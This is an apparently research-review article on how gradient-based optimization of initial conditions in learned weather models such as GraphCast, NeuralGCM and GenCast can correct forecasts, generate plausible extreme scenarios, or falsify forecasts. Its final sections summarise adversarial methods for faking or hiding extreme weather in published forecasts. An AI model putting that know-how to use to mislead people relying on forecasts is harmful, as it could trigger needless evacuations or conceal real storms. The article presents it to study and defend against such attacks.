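Rank-1 corrections to 64 of GraphCast's matrices contain 90,112 numbers, equal to about 0.25% of the model's weight count. Fitted separately to each start time, they lowered the day-ten error by 86%, close to the reduction Vonich and Hakim got by altering the 10.8 million numbers in the initial condition. Raising the rank to 32 added only 1%. Correcting a single matrix, with 1,536 numbers, lowered the day-ten error by 71%.

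Vonich and Hakim next optimized the state and the weights together. They penalized the size of each change and tried eleven balances between the two penalties, ranging from changing almost only the weights to changing almost only the state. GraphCast's error in 500 hPa height, averaged over ten days, fell by 74% to 80% in every case. The forecast error alone therefore can't show how much of the original error came from the analysis.

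The transfer to Pangu-Weather rose steadily from nothing to 13% as the state took a larger share, except in the first day or two. Vonich and Hakim had expected it to peak somewhere in the middle, where the weights could absorb GraphCast's own faults and leave a cleaner state. But between the balanced setting and the one that relied almost wholly on the state, Pangu-Weather's gain rose only from 8% to 13%, while GraphCast's gain from the altered state alone rose from 29% to 75%.

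The final experiment used Pangu-Weather as a check during the optimization. In each round, GraphCast's gradient supplied one proposed change to the state and one to the weights. Vonich and Hakim kept the change to the state only if it reduced the ten-day height error in both models. If it reduced the error only in GraphCast, they kept the change to the weights instead. Otherwise they kept neither. In the first stage, with a five-day window, 17% of the proposals went into the state and 45% into the weights. In the second, with a ten-day window, the shares fell to 10% and 22%.

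| How the starting state was optimized | Height error removed in GraphCast | Height error removed in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Through GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| With Pangu-Weather as a check | 31% | 21% |

These figures refer to the altered state alone, without the change in weights, and to the typical error rather than its square.

Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21% when many of the changes were left out, which is the best evidence so far that compensation is real. The technical reasons for weak transfer apply equally to both rows, which share the same dates, missing inputs and interpolation. These can shrink the benefit of a correction, but they don't explain why Pangu-Weather did better with fewer of the changes. Some of the changes from GraphCast's gradient must have harmed Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also directly observed that continued optimization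 through GraphCast could eventually make Pangu-Weather worse while GraphCast kept improving.

The check is cruder than the table suggests. On half of the dates, the unchecked optimization gave a better Pangu-Weather forecast than the checked one when stopped at the best round for Pangu-Weather. The 21% also isn't an independent result, because Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes that lowered Pangu-Weather's error against ERA5. States chosen this way can also partly compensate for Pangu-Weather's faults, especially those it shares with GraphCast. A third model not used in the selection would give a fairer figure.

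We also can't treat the change in weights as a measurement of GraphCast's faults. The new weights and the checked state together removed 75% of the height error, nearly as much as the unchecked state did. The same weights improved the forecast from the unaltered ERA5 state by 7% on day one but made it 9% worse on day five. A general repair should work from any reasonable starting state, so these weights had adapted to one particular altered state. Vonich and Hakim say the weights could be a correction specific to that state, or simply overfitting.

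### The average change and the tropical circulation

Besides the forecasts, the perturbations themselves offer evidence, because a correction should match a known fault of ERA5. Vonich and Hakim averaged their 732 perturbations for 2020 and found an orderly pattern, strongest in the tropics and subtropics. The average perturbation moistened the air and strengthened the upward motion near the Intertropical Convergence Zone, the belt of rain close to the equator. It dried the middle troposphere and strengthened the sinking motion over the subtropical oceans. It also cooled the air about 1.5 km up over the subtropical regions where low cloud decks form.

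Together, these changes strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at height, sinks in the subtropics and returns near the surface. They move north and south with the seasons, as the real circulation does, and the humidity changes suggest stronger summer monsoons in East Asia and northern Australia. Independent work also suggests that the Hadley circulation is too weak in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2024 study that found weaker divergent winds in ERA5 and a 2025 study by Pikovnik and Zaplotnik, who used balloon measurements to show that ERA5 underestimates the poleward flow at height.

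This match is the strongest sign of a real correction, but the optimization scores its forecasts against ERA5 itself. If ERA5's Hadley circulation is too weak on day zero, it is also too weak on day ten, so correcting the initial state would not by itself bring the forecast's tropics closer to ERA5. The optimization may strengthen the circulation because more accurate tropics help GraphCast forecast the weather elsewhere, or because GraphCast lets the circulation weaken as it runs and a stronger start offsets the drift. The second would be compensation. By the rule of thumb from the older transplants, a persistent bias like this is also more likely to come from the model than from the analysis. Vonich and Hakim accept that correction and compensation remain hard to tell apart because GraphCast learned from ERA5.

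The average is also a small part of each perturbation. Temperature changes at 850 hPa have a typical standard deviation of 0.33 K, while the average pattern has a typical size of about 0.04 K, so it accounts for about 1.5% of their variance. This is consistent with the gain of only 1–2% from adding the average to every starting state. Nearly all of the improvement comes from date-specific changes, and neither the balloon studies nor the Hadley pattern can show that those changes correct the analysis.

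The changes specific to one date are not random, though. Vonich and Hakim optimized each start time separately, yet perturbations 12 hours apart resemble each other, and the resemblance fades over 1 to 1.5 days for temperature and wind. This fits both explanations, since an error in the analysis can persist from one cycle to the next and a model can mishandle the same weather system twice. But a map of how much the optimized changes to temperature vary shows a faint web that clearly comes from GraphCast, because it follows the edges and corners of the mesh on which the network passes information.

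Vonich and Hakim repeated the experiment with MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis, using twelve cases, one from the first day of each month of 2020. The forecasts improved at least as much as with ERA5, so the gain doesn't depend on scoring against the reanalysis GraphCast was trained on. But the repeat still used GraphCast, so it can't show whether the optimized states correct errors in the analysis or compensate for errors in the model. There may even be more model error to compensate for with MERRA-2, because Vonich and Hakim attribute part of the larger errors in its control forecasts to GraphCast's adaptation to ERA5.

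### Is this an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a small change to a network's input, computed to change its output. Classic examples fool image classifiers, in some cases by altering one pixel. Vonich and Hakim raise the possibility that their method affects GraphCast in a similar way, but they give several reasons to doubt it. They also concede that adversarial changes sometimes transfer between networks, so better forecasts from Pangu-Weather would not rule out this possibility.

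Their first reply is that an attack maximizes the loss, whereas they minimize it. This distinguishes their method from an untargeted attack, which aims to make the output as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\varepsilon$ a limit on the size of the change. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output and moves the model towards it:

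$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\bigr)$$

This is also a minimization. When the target is the weather that occurred, it is the same problem as Vonich and Hakim's, apart from the explicit size limit. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes attacks on weather models in this form, as gradient descent on a loss, and reports that the resulting changes were meteorologically unrealistic. Researchers have already used the same kind of optimization to reach chosen outcomes. Whittaker and Di Luca used it to intensify the 2021 heatwave, and Hakim and Agrawal used it to alter the track of Hurricane Fiona, as Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) note in *Extremes on Rewind*. Vonich and Hakim's work differs because its target is the weather that occurred, so there is a real correction to find, but optimizing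 toward that target doesn't show that the method found it.

Vonich and Hakim's second reply is that all 732 optimizations levelled off at a similar error, and that ten times as many rounds barely lowered it. They take this uniformity as a sign of a robust procedure. It does suggest that the search is not getting stuck at random, but it is weak evidence that the altered state is right. In the 2017 experiments, the loss also levelled off when only the weights could change, and at almost the same point (76% of the loss removed, against 79% when the state was optimized). Those weight-only runs started from ERA5's own state, so the loss can level off uniformly without any correction of the analysis.

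The third reply is that the optimization has to match far more values than it can adjust. Over 14 days it adjusts two states to match 56 consecutive ones, and over 32 days the adjustable values amount to only about 1.6% of the target values. Vonich and Hakim argue that this requires a highly precise and distinct starting state, which an accidental trick would be unlikely to supply. The argument would be strong if the target values were unrelated, because no one can fit a hundred random numbers by adjusting two.

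But successive weather maps are closely related, and the control forecast already follows them for several days, so the optimization has to supply only the few patterns that grow and send the forecast off course. In the LoRA result, adjusting just 1,536 numbers, without changing the analysis, removed 71% of the day-ten error in a forecast of some 200 million values. Having fewer free values than targets therefore does little to rule out compensation. It may still make an arbitrary glitch less likely, since a change that exploits a quirk of the network at one time step has to keep working through all the later ones.

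Vonich and Hakim also point to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which argues that adversarial changes often work because they alter patterns that help predict the answer in the training data but that people don't notice or use. By this reasoning, GraphCast may respond to real but subtle signals in ERA5. However, a pattern can be predictive within ERA5 and still come from the way ERA5 is made, for instance from a recurring fault in the model behind it. Two networks trained on ERA5 could both learn the pattern, and a change that exploits it would then transfer from one to the other. This argument helps explain the perturbations, but it also weakens the Pangu-Weather test as evidence that they correct the analysis.

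A better defence comes from how the perturbations behave. In a workshop presentation, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) optimized GraphCast's five-day forecast of Storm Pedro, which brought floods to France and gusts of 36 metres per second to Spain in February 2026. The sensitive regions leaned upstream with height, as they do in adjoint calculations. The perturbation was largest near a ridge of high pressure, grew quickly along the jet stream, and drew its energy from the temperature contrast in the background flow, as mid-latitude storms do. Doyle and Lloveras also report that gradients from learned models and physics-based adjoints correlated at 0.7 or more in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. This is much broader support than the single Xynthia comparison, though a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

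In the algebra at the start of this section, this evidence concerns $L$, the model's response to a change in its initial conditions. If $L$ is roughly right, the perturbation is not exploiting a nonsensical response, and "adversarial attack" is a misleading name for it, at least over the first days. The evidence has no bearing on $m$, the model's own error. If GraphCast moves a trough across the Atlantic too slowly, for example, the optimization can start the trough slightly too far east so that it arrives on time. The trough would then develop in a physically realistic way despite starting in the wrong place.

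### The missing physics-based run

The next step is to start a physics-based model from the optimized states. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may share faults because both learned from ERA5. A physics-based model has faults too, but it should share fewer of theirs, so if the optimized states improved its forecasts, the improvement would be much harder to explain as compensation. Vonich and Hakim named this test as future work in the 2020 study. Their 2017 study still relied on Pangu-Weather, and as of November 2026 no group appears to have published a physics-based run.

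The IFS might run better from ERA5 than from a truer state, because ERA5 inherits some errors from the IFS, the model used to produce it. A model from another centre would give a cleaner test, with the perturbation added to that centre's own analysis and an unaltered run as the control. The small-scale noise in the optimized states is another problem. GraphCast damps it in its first step, but a physics-based model might turn it into spurious waves. The 2017 joint optimization penalizes small-scale roughness for this reason, so its states would be better to try. A failed run from the 2020 states would be hard to interpret, since the noise alone could have caused the failure.

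If a perturbation corrects ERA5, the altered state should agree better with measurements that ERA5 did not use, which could be checked without running a forecast. Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models*, proposed such a comparison for cases over Europe, using conventional observations and high-quality local reanalyses. They also planned to identify which parts of the input the network ignores, since changes there would not affect the forecast and so would not indicate errors in ERA5. Three of the four researchers work at ECMWF, which has the data for the comparison, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

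Storm Pedro would be a good case for such a check. Between 13 and 19 February 2026, three research campaigns flew more than 20 missions over the region and released many dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall. GraphCast's optimized perturbation starts on 13 February, partly in the same area. Only measurements that ERA5 had not used would count as independent, so the test would depend on how many of those there are.

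## Can the same method produce an extreme event that never happened?

Vonich and Hakim optimized towards the weather that occurred. A researcher can run the same algorithm towards an invented outcome, such as a deeper storm or a hotter week, by replacing the ERA5 values in the loss with that outcome.

When the target outcome is invented, the loss no longer ties the first days of the forecast to the real weather, so the optimization must also penalize the size of the perturbation. A target further from the control forecast requires a larger perturbation. In the earlier toy example, a target ten times as far away would need ten times as much of the pattern.

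A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is plausible but has never been observed. A "storyline" is a physically consistent sequence of weather that leads to such an event.

### A hotter heatwave

Whittaker and Di Luca, climate scientists in Montréal, built a storyline from the Pacific Northwest heatwave in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*. They ran NeuralGCM on its 2.8° grid for 11 days from ERA5's state for 21 June 2021, eight days before the peak, and minimized

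$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{\overline{T}_{1000}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{(\Delta x_i)^2}{(\Delta x_{\text{ref},i})^2}$$

Here $\overline{T}_{1000}$ is the temperature at the 1000 hPa level, close to the ground, averaged over the region and the last five days. It is in the denominator, so the first term shrinks as the region gets hotter. $T_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed temperature that sets the scale. The second term adds up the squared changes to each variable in the starting state, relative to that variable's average size. The weights $\lambda_i$ on the wind variables were ten times those on temperature and humidity.

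This loss has no target temperature and rewards any extra heat, so the result depends on when the search stops. After 50 steps the regional temperature peaked at 37.0°C, and a second run of 75 steps reached 38.9°C. The second run also halved all the loss weights, but the overall scale of the loss has little effect on the Adam optimizer, so the extra 1.9°C probably came from the 25 additional steps. A longer search might have gone higher.

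Whittaker and Di Luca report an optimized heatwave up to 3.7°C more intense than the most extreme member of a 75-member NeuralGCM ensemble. Its peak was 14°C above the ensemble mean. Part of that gap is forecast error, because NeuralGCM's ordinary forecast from eight days ahead fell about 6°C short of the peaks in ERA5. If the ensemble mean fell equally short, the optimized peak was still roughly 8°C above the ERA5 peak.

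The starting state also changed a lot. The largest temperature change was 5.0 K in the 75-step run, and the largest change in west–east wind was 8.4 metres per second in the 50-step run. Vonich and Hakim's largest temperature change for the same heatwave was 0.81 K. Whittaker and Di Luca defend the size of their changes by pointing out that their ensemble members differed from the ensemble mean by up to 7.6 K and 12.7 metres per second. But that ensemble varies the model's learned physics, not its starting state, so its spread doesn't measure how uncertain the analysis of 21 June was. The atmosphere could perhaps have been in the altered state, but it is much harder to believe that it actually was and that ERA5 missed it.

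The heat seems to have developed realistically. Six days before the peak, the altered forecast differed little from the control. The differences then grew into higher ridges and deeper troughs around the hemisphere, mostly in a pattern with three waves around the globe. Real heatwaves often come with amplified waves of this length. The air near the ground was dry and the west–east wind was weak, but both stayed within the range of the ensemble. NeuralGCM doesn't represent the extra heating that comes from drying soil, so Whittaker and Di Luca think their estimate is probably conservative. When they repeated the optimization on a 1.4° grid, the temperature again exceeded that of every ensemble member.

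They also estimate that the method needs a third less computation, because 50 steps replace 75 forecasts. But each step needs a backward pass as well as a forecast, so the saving probably disappears. Using the gradient produces a hotter outcome for a similar amount of computation.

### Turning Fiona into Sandy

Hakim and Agrawal searched for a small change to the atmosphere of 22 September 2022 that would have put Hurricane Fiona, 48 hours later, at the place where Superstorm Sandy came ashore in October 2012. Sandy killed more than a hundred people after it turned west into the New Jersey coast. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that a storm takes such a track about once in 700 years. Fiona took a more ordinary path, north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia.

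The loss described earlier measures the height of the 1000 hPa surface at one grid point near 38° north and 73° west. Its target is −1,000 m, which corresponds to a sea-level pressure of about 890 hPa, roughly 50 hPa below Sandy's minimum of 940. The target therefore mainly pushes the pressure down, and the size penalty determines how deep the storm gets. With the standard penalty, the pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 in the control. Making the penalty five times as heavy produces a storm exactly as deep as Sandy.

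Over roughly the first 200 of the 1,000 optimization rounds, the storm's forecast position shifted from Nova Scotia to the target on the mid-Atlantic coast. The later rounds mainly strengthened the storm there. In the final version, Fiona stays close to its usual track for 36 hours and then turns sharply west, while its central pressure drops from 952 to 919 hPa in 12 hours.

The turn depends on a trough in the jet stream. In the control forecast, the trough and the hurricane stay separate. The perturbation weakens the trough slightly at the start and moves it a little west. The hurricane and the trough then circle each other and merge into one deep storm.

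Hakim and Agrawal split the perturbation in two to see which changes mattered. When they kept only the changes in a box around the hurricane, between 15° and 35° north and 60° and 80° west, the forecast resembled the control, with Fiona moving north somewhat more slowly. When they kept only the changes outside the box, the storm was similar to the full result but weaker, at 954 hPa. Most of the effect therefore comes from changes to the surrounding flow. Adding the changes inside the box to those outside it deepens the storm by another 35 hPa.

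The model's coarse grid may exaggerate the role of the surroundings. Its cells are about 300 km wide, too large to resolve a hurricane's core. For much of the control forecast, Fiona's central pressure was 985 to 990 hPa, while the real storm's was 930 to 935 hPa. Because the model barely represents the hurricane, the optimization has little of the storm itself to change, and Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that this could explain their finding.

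### Other storms, shorter windows and finer grids

Hakim and Agrawal then applied the same settings to four more Atlantic hurricanes that had moved north offshore in September or October.

| Hurricane | Window | Control pressure at the end (hPa) | Optimized pressure at the end (hPa) | Change in the hurricane's pressure at the start (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 976 | 919 | −8 |
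| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 985 | 929 | −1 |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 984 | 936 | 0 |
| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 989 | 930 | 0 |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 986 | 922 | −4 |

All five produced a storm on the coast deeper than Sandy, and the four new hurricanes needed almost no change in their own initial strength. Hakim and Agrawal picked them by eye for tracks like Fiona's and Sandy's, so the perfect success rate applies to storms of that kind and is weak evidence about hurricanes in general.

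The method needs enough time before the target to turn Hurricane Fiona. A 24-hour window gave much the same result as a 48-hour one. With 12 hours, Fiona kept close to its normal course, and a separate storm formed on the coast at the target.

Hakim and Agrawal also ran the altered starting state through finer versions of NeuralGCM. The minimum pressure was 927 hPa on the 1.4° grid and 929 hPa on the 0.7° grid, and the storm stayed within one coarse grid cell of its original position. Each version's network was trained separately, so the agreement is meaningful. But the versions share a design and a source of training data, and interpolating the starting state from a 2.8° grid adds no detail to it.

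The method has been less successful on a much finer grid. In the conference abstract *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) applied the same kind of search to a 0.25° version of GraphCast. They could control the tracks of tropical cyclones, but the altered forecasts lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, pressure and wind, and were even more blurred than GraphCast's usual ones. A version of the model retuned to preserve small-scale detail had the same problem. Steering a storm seems to carry over to fine grids better than creating a realistic intense one.

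### Directed search compared with chance

Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts from random perturbations, and none came near the optimized storm. The storms were weaker, and their positions varied mostly along Fiona's usual track, with much less scatter to either side. From these results, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such perturbations would produce a storm close to the optimized one.

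The comparison somewhat favors the directed search. The random perturbations changed only temperature, while the optimization could also change wind and pressure. Hakim and Agrawal also matched the size of the random perturbations to the optimized ones over a strip of ocean between 40° and 60° west. That strip lies east of the hurricane, but the trough that mattered most was to the hurricane's west. If the optimized perturbation was larger there than in the strip, the random ones were too small around the trough.

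A storm can be physically possible even if it never appears in a large random ensemble, as Sandy illustrates. Lin and colleagues used cBottle-video, a network that generates 66-hour weather sequences, to make 1,000 forecasts of Sandy starting less than three days before landfall. At the end of the forecasts, none of the storms they could track was as deep as the real one, which was at 950.7 hPa in ERA5, and 99.3% of them were too far east. They caution that the model's shortcomings may be part of the reason.

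Even large random noise can do little harm to a forecast. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, added noise to the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, as Hurricane Florence approached the US coast. They drew a separate Gaussian error for every variable at every grid point, scaled to between 2% and 50% of that variable's standard deviation. At each noise level they ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours and measured how far the predicted storm was from the real track.

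The error in Florence's track stayed low and stable with up to 10% noise. It rose from 20% onward, but even at 50% the forecast storm moved in roughly the right direction. The forecasts made Florence too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero, so those errors came from the model rather than the noise.

Averaging helps explain why the track survived the noise. Suppose a temperature field has a standard deviation of 15 K. Noise of 10% then means a typical error of 1.5 K at every point, which is more than the usual error of an analysis. A box of 10° by 10° holds 1,600 points on this model's grid, and independent errors largely cancel, so the average error over the box is only about $1.5/\sqrt{1600} \approx 0.04$ K. The large-scale flow that steers a hurricane therefore hardly changes.

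Biased noise can't cancel in this way, and when Lizerbram and colleagues added it, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. They suggest that the shifted values no longer matched the statistics the network uses to standardize its input. But even the smallest bias was 2% of a variable's mean, which for a temperature of 250 K is 5 K over the whole globe. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to the small systematic errors of a real analysis.

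Lizerbram and colleagues tested FourCastNetv2 only with noise, so their results don't show that it is hard to steer. A model can be robust to noise and still be sensitive to a change computed from its gradient. Baño-Medina and colleagues used the same type of network for Storm Xynthia, and a perturbation that followed the gradient clearly changed the storm's winds.

### Typhoon Chanthu

The Fiona experiments do not show whether the gradient-based optimization relies on something peculiar to a learned model. Pu and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations with the learned model FuXi and adding them to the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a physics-based regional model run on a 15 km grid.

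Their loss measures how much the wind, temperature and surface pressure differ from the control forecast after five days, in a 10° by 10° box around the typhoon's predicted position. The optimization makes this difference as large as possible without specifying where the typhoon should go, and moving it out of the box is an effective way to do that. For Typhoon Chanthu, which curved north past Taiwan in September 2021, the optimized perturbation sent the forecast storm west towards southern China.

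By the fifth day, Chanthu was more than 1,400 km off its control track in both FuXi and WRF. FuXi's average five-day track error over the 12 typhoons in the study was 272 km, about a fifth of that displacement. The perturbation also produced similar patterns of pressure change in the two models. Vonich and Hakim's improved starting states have not yet been run in a physics-based model like WRF.

The optimized perturbations had a larger effect than random noise of equal size for all 12 typhoons and in both models. They also had a larger effect than the errors of a real 36-hour FuXi forecast valid at the starting time. That is a harder comparison, because real forecast errors are shaped like weather systems and don't cancel over a small area the way independent noise at each grid point does.

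Pu and colleagues also varied the limit on the perturbation's energy. With a limit of 0.1 m² s⁻², the perturbation stayed within about 600 km of Chanthu's centre and moved the storm by less than 400 km in five days. At 0.4, the limit in the main experiments, it covered the typhoon and areas more than 2,000 km away. At 0.8, it reached well into the mid-latitudes over western China, and the typhoon came ashore about 1,600 km from its control position. At 1.6, the changes in the mid-latitudes grew stronger and extended to a low-pressure system near 45° north.

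Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so raising the energy limit from 0.1 to 0.4 only doubles the typical change in wind or temperature, yet the displacement more than tripled. Doubling the limit to 0.8 raised the amplitude by about 40% but added only a couple of hundred kilometres to the displacement. A linear calculation would not reproduce the jump or the levelling off.

Pu and colleagues attribute the spread to the greater natural variability of large weather systems. With a small limit, the most effective change is close to the typhoon. A larger limit allows changes to distant troughs and ridges, which alter the flow that carries the typhoon. A longer optimization window also spreads the perturbation. A perturbation optimized for 24 hours was concentrated near the storm's centre, with wind changes above 2 metres per second, and its influence on the track faded after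 two days. The one optimized for five days extended from the western Pacific to western China and kept pushing the storm off course.

These results help with the doubt about Fiona by showing that the importance of a storm's surroundings can't come only from a coarse grid. FuXi's 0.25° grid is about eleven times finer than the one Hakim and Agrawal used, and changes far from the storm still mattered most for Typhoons Chanthu and Maysak. Changes within the storm's core had the largest effect on Typhoon Chan-hom, however. For all three typhoons, the full perturbation moved the storm much further than any one part did, just as producing the deepest Fiona required both parts of its perturbation.

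The WRF runs are good evidence that gradients from a learned model can identify changes that also strongly affect a physics-based model. They don't validate the hotter heatwave or the altered Fiona. Pu and colleagues displaced storms without choosing where the storms would go, and left typhoon intensity for future work. Neither NeuralGCM study includes a physics-based run, and both recommend one. Fiona needs such a run most, because the question is what happens when a model can resolve the hurricane's core.

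### How likely are these events?

The optimization produces a starting state and a forecast but doesn't estimate the probability of either. Hakim and Agrawal write that their results appear to suggest that Sandy-like outcomes lie close to many ordinary storms. "Close" here means that the perturbation is small. A nearby state can still be extremely unlikely if it requires an unusual combination of changes in many places at once.

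Hakim and Agrawal made one rough check against observations. The trough that merges with Fiona reached −22°C at 500 hPa at 12 UTC on 23 September. In records going back to the early 1960s, the lowest temperatures that weather balloons had measured at that level on that date and hour were −21°C at Wallops Island, Virginia, and −20°C at nearby Sterling, though Sterling had recorded −23°C on a 21 September. So the trough is about as cold as any observed there at that time of year, and the event also requires a hurricane in the right place at the same moment. Hakim and Agrawal suggest combining the two probabilities to estimate how rare the whole event is, but they haven't done so.

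Rare-event sampling is better suited to estimating probabilities. It runs many simulations, repeatedly drops those heading away from the extreme, and copies those heading towards it. Because the algorithm tracks how many copies it has made, a researcher can calculate how often the event would occur without this selection. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), each copy receives a random change to its surface pressure, which must be large enough to make the copies diverge but too small to distort the final statistics. Because the sampling doesn't follow a gradient, it needs many more simulations to reach a chosen outcome.

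Other researchers start from the extreme event and generate weather that could have led to it. Lin and colleagues argue that optimization explores only states close to one observed state, whereas an extreme event may have many different histories. They generated 1,000 sequences that all end with Sandy at the coast, and the storms began a median of about 440 km from the real starting point. Lin and Barnes (2026), in *Run it Back*, trained a network to step backwards in time for the same purpose. Up to 22% of its sequences became unstable within 66 hours, and some of its versions of Sandy began implausibly far inland. The optimized scenarios avoid such implausible starting points because each one starts near a real day's weather and runs forward through a model.

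### What the scenarios are for

Reliable weather records are short compared with the time between the worst events, so a region may never have experienced the storm or heatwave that would harm it most. Hakim and Agrawal propose using their scenarios for emergency planning, infrastructure design and insurance. They also want to use the scenarios to study how extreme storms form and to train learned models on events missing from the historical record.

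Emergency planners can use a scenario without knowing its exact probability. A city can rehearse for a storm that turns towards the coast with 12 hours' notice, and a detailed sequence of wind and pressure is more useful for this than a statistic. A hospital or grid operator could test its cooling and power supply against the hotter version of the 2021 heatwave, as long as it treats the extra degrees as one model's estimate.

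Engineers and insurers usually also need to know how likely a storm is. An engineer often designs a sea wall for the flood expected once in a given number of years, and an insurer sets a premium by multiplying the damage a storm would cause by the chance that it will occur. They can calculate the damage from the optimized Fiona, but the method doesn't estimate the storm's probability. For now, they can use it to check whether a structure or a company would survive, but not to set a design standard or a premium.

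## How does improving a forecast differ from falsifying one?

Hakim and Agrawal openly present their altered Fiona as an invented storm. Someone else could run the same kind of search and pass the result off as a real forecast, to set off a needless evacuation or to hide an approaching storm. Several groups have tested how far this is possible with learned weather models. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tests GenCast, and *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests FourCastNet. Like Vonich and Hakim, both groups start from ERA5 and follow a gradient back to the initial condition, but most of the rest of their method is different.

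| | Correcting a past forecast | Falsifying a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reduce the error in all variables over the globe | Change one quantity in one area, or move one storm |
| Source of the target | ERA5's record of what happened | The falsifier's choice |
| Values altered | Every weather variable at every grid point, at two input times | The same in the GenCast study, and one variable in the main FourCastNet tests. A real falsifier would probably control far fewer |
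| Limit on size | No explicit limit, though short steps keep the change small | A cap or penalty, so that the change passes for ordinary error |
| Access to the model | Full, because the gradient requires the weights | Full, by assumption |
| Measure of success | Lower error against ERA5, and a gain in a second model | The forecast reaches the chosen value and nobody notices |

The assumption of full access is reasonable for now, because the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and Aurora have published their weights. Without the weights, the task is much harder. Imgrund and colleagues point out that methods that learn only from a model's outputs usually need thousands of trials, while a forecast centre runs its model on one real starting state at a time. At one trial every 12 hours, even 1,000 trials would take 500 days.

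### A falsifier doesn't need the true outcome

The earlier equation for a correction also shows why falsifying is the easier problem in one respect:

$$L\delta \approx -(Le + m)$$

Here $L$ is the model's response to the perturbation $\delta$. The right-hand side is the forecast's miss, which comes from errors in the analysis ($e$) and the model ($m$), and nobody knows it until the weather has happened. A falsifier who wants to shift the forecast by some amount $s$ needs only

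$$L\delta \approx s.$$

Neither error appears in this equation. The falsifier chooses $s$, and anyone with the weights and a starting state can compute $L$ today. The remaining, smaller obstacle is time, because the starting state isn't final until the centre has finished its analysis, and the forecast starts soon afterwards.

The falsifier's change also doesn't have to be right about the atmosphere. Whether a change corrects the analysis or merely offsets the model's faults is a central question for Vonich and Hakim, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to alter the published forecast. A spurious response in the network, such as the unexplained dependence on conditions high in the atmosphere found in the Xynthia study, gets in the way of correction but may be useful to a falsifier. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* similarly distinguishes plausible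 variations in the state of the atmosphere from adversarial changes that exploit model artifacts.

For the same reason, the weak transfer from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather is evidence against the optimized states being corrections, but it does not protect people who rely on GraphCast. A change that distorts only one model's forecast is enough to mislead people who act on that forecast.

A falsifier may also care about only one number, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature in one city, whereas a 14-day correction has to match about 300 million values. The falsifier can pick the city and the day to exploit the model's weaknesses.

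### What a falsifier has to do that a researcher doesn't

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for falsifying a forecast without being detected. The forecast must reach the chosen values at the target and stay nearly the same everywhere else. The altered input must be close to the original. It must also keep the natural relationships between neighbouring places and successive times, such as the similarity of weather at adjacent grid points.

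These requirements conflict. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an existing method produced a false forecast of heavy rain over Iowa, but it left discernible changes in the input far from Iowa and disturbed the input's spatial pattern. Their own method kept the input closer to the original and more realistic, while hitting the target about as well as other methods. The example comes from a small network that forecasts for 1,320 grid points over North America, so it is weak evidence about the size of the conflict in a global model. The conflict should be general, though, because a tighter limit on the input leaves less room to change the output.

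None of this applies to Vonich and Hakim. If their optimized state looked odd in places, that would be a scientific problem, but it wouldn't make the experiment fail.

Other software also processes a forecast after the weather model produces it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) targeted the tropical cyclone track that a separate program extracts from the forecast fields. In their example, they bend Hurricane Maria's projected track in a ten-day GraphCast forecast towards a region with many oil refineries. They distinguish between altering the model's input and altering its output before the tracking program reads it, and they concentrate on the output. Altering the output doesn't depend on small errors growing in the atmosphere, so that part of their work doesn't show how sensitive GraphCast is to its initial condition.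 They then use the altered outputs to guide the search for altered inputs, which is the harder problem.

### False and hidden extremes in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues tested GenCast on its 1° grid. They picked 100 of the 1,000 most populous urban centres at random and gave each a random date in 2022. For each place, they tried to produce false extremes of wind, temperature and rain by altering the model's input two days before the target time. An event counted as extreme if its departure from normal for the place and season exceeded a threshold based on the most extreme 1% in the ERA5 record. Because GenCast is random by design, they judged each attempt by the median of a five-member ensemble.

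The forecasts reached the threshold at noise levels of about 0.08% on average for temperature and wind, and below 0.05% for rain. At the largest level allowed, 0.25%, the average increase was 24.6°C in temperature, 30.7 metres per second in wind and 221 mm in 12-hour rainfall. Places further from the equator needed slightly more noise.

Such numbers are hard to believe as real weather. At the average error growth rate in the 2021 heatwave forecast, a typical error grows only about 1.6-fold in two days. A directed change grows faster than an average one, and many tiny changes can add up. Even so, 25 degrees of extra heat in two days from a barely altered start suggests that the search found weaknesses in GenCast as well as real instabilities in the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues did not run the altered states through a second model, which could have distinguished the two, though the distinction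 wouldn't matter to someone trying to falsify a forecast.

They also tried to hide three real events, starting about two and a half days before each peaked. GenCast forecast all three correctly from the unaltered state.

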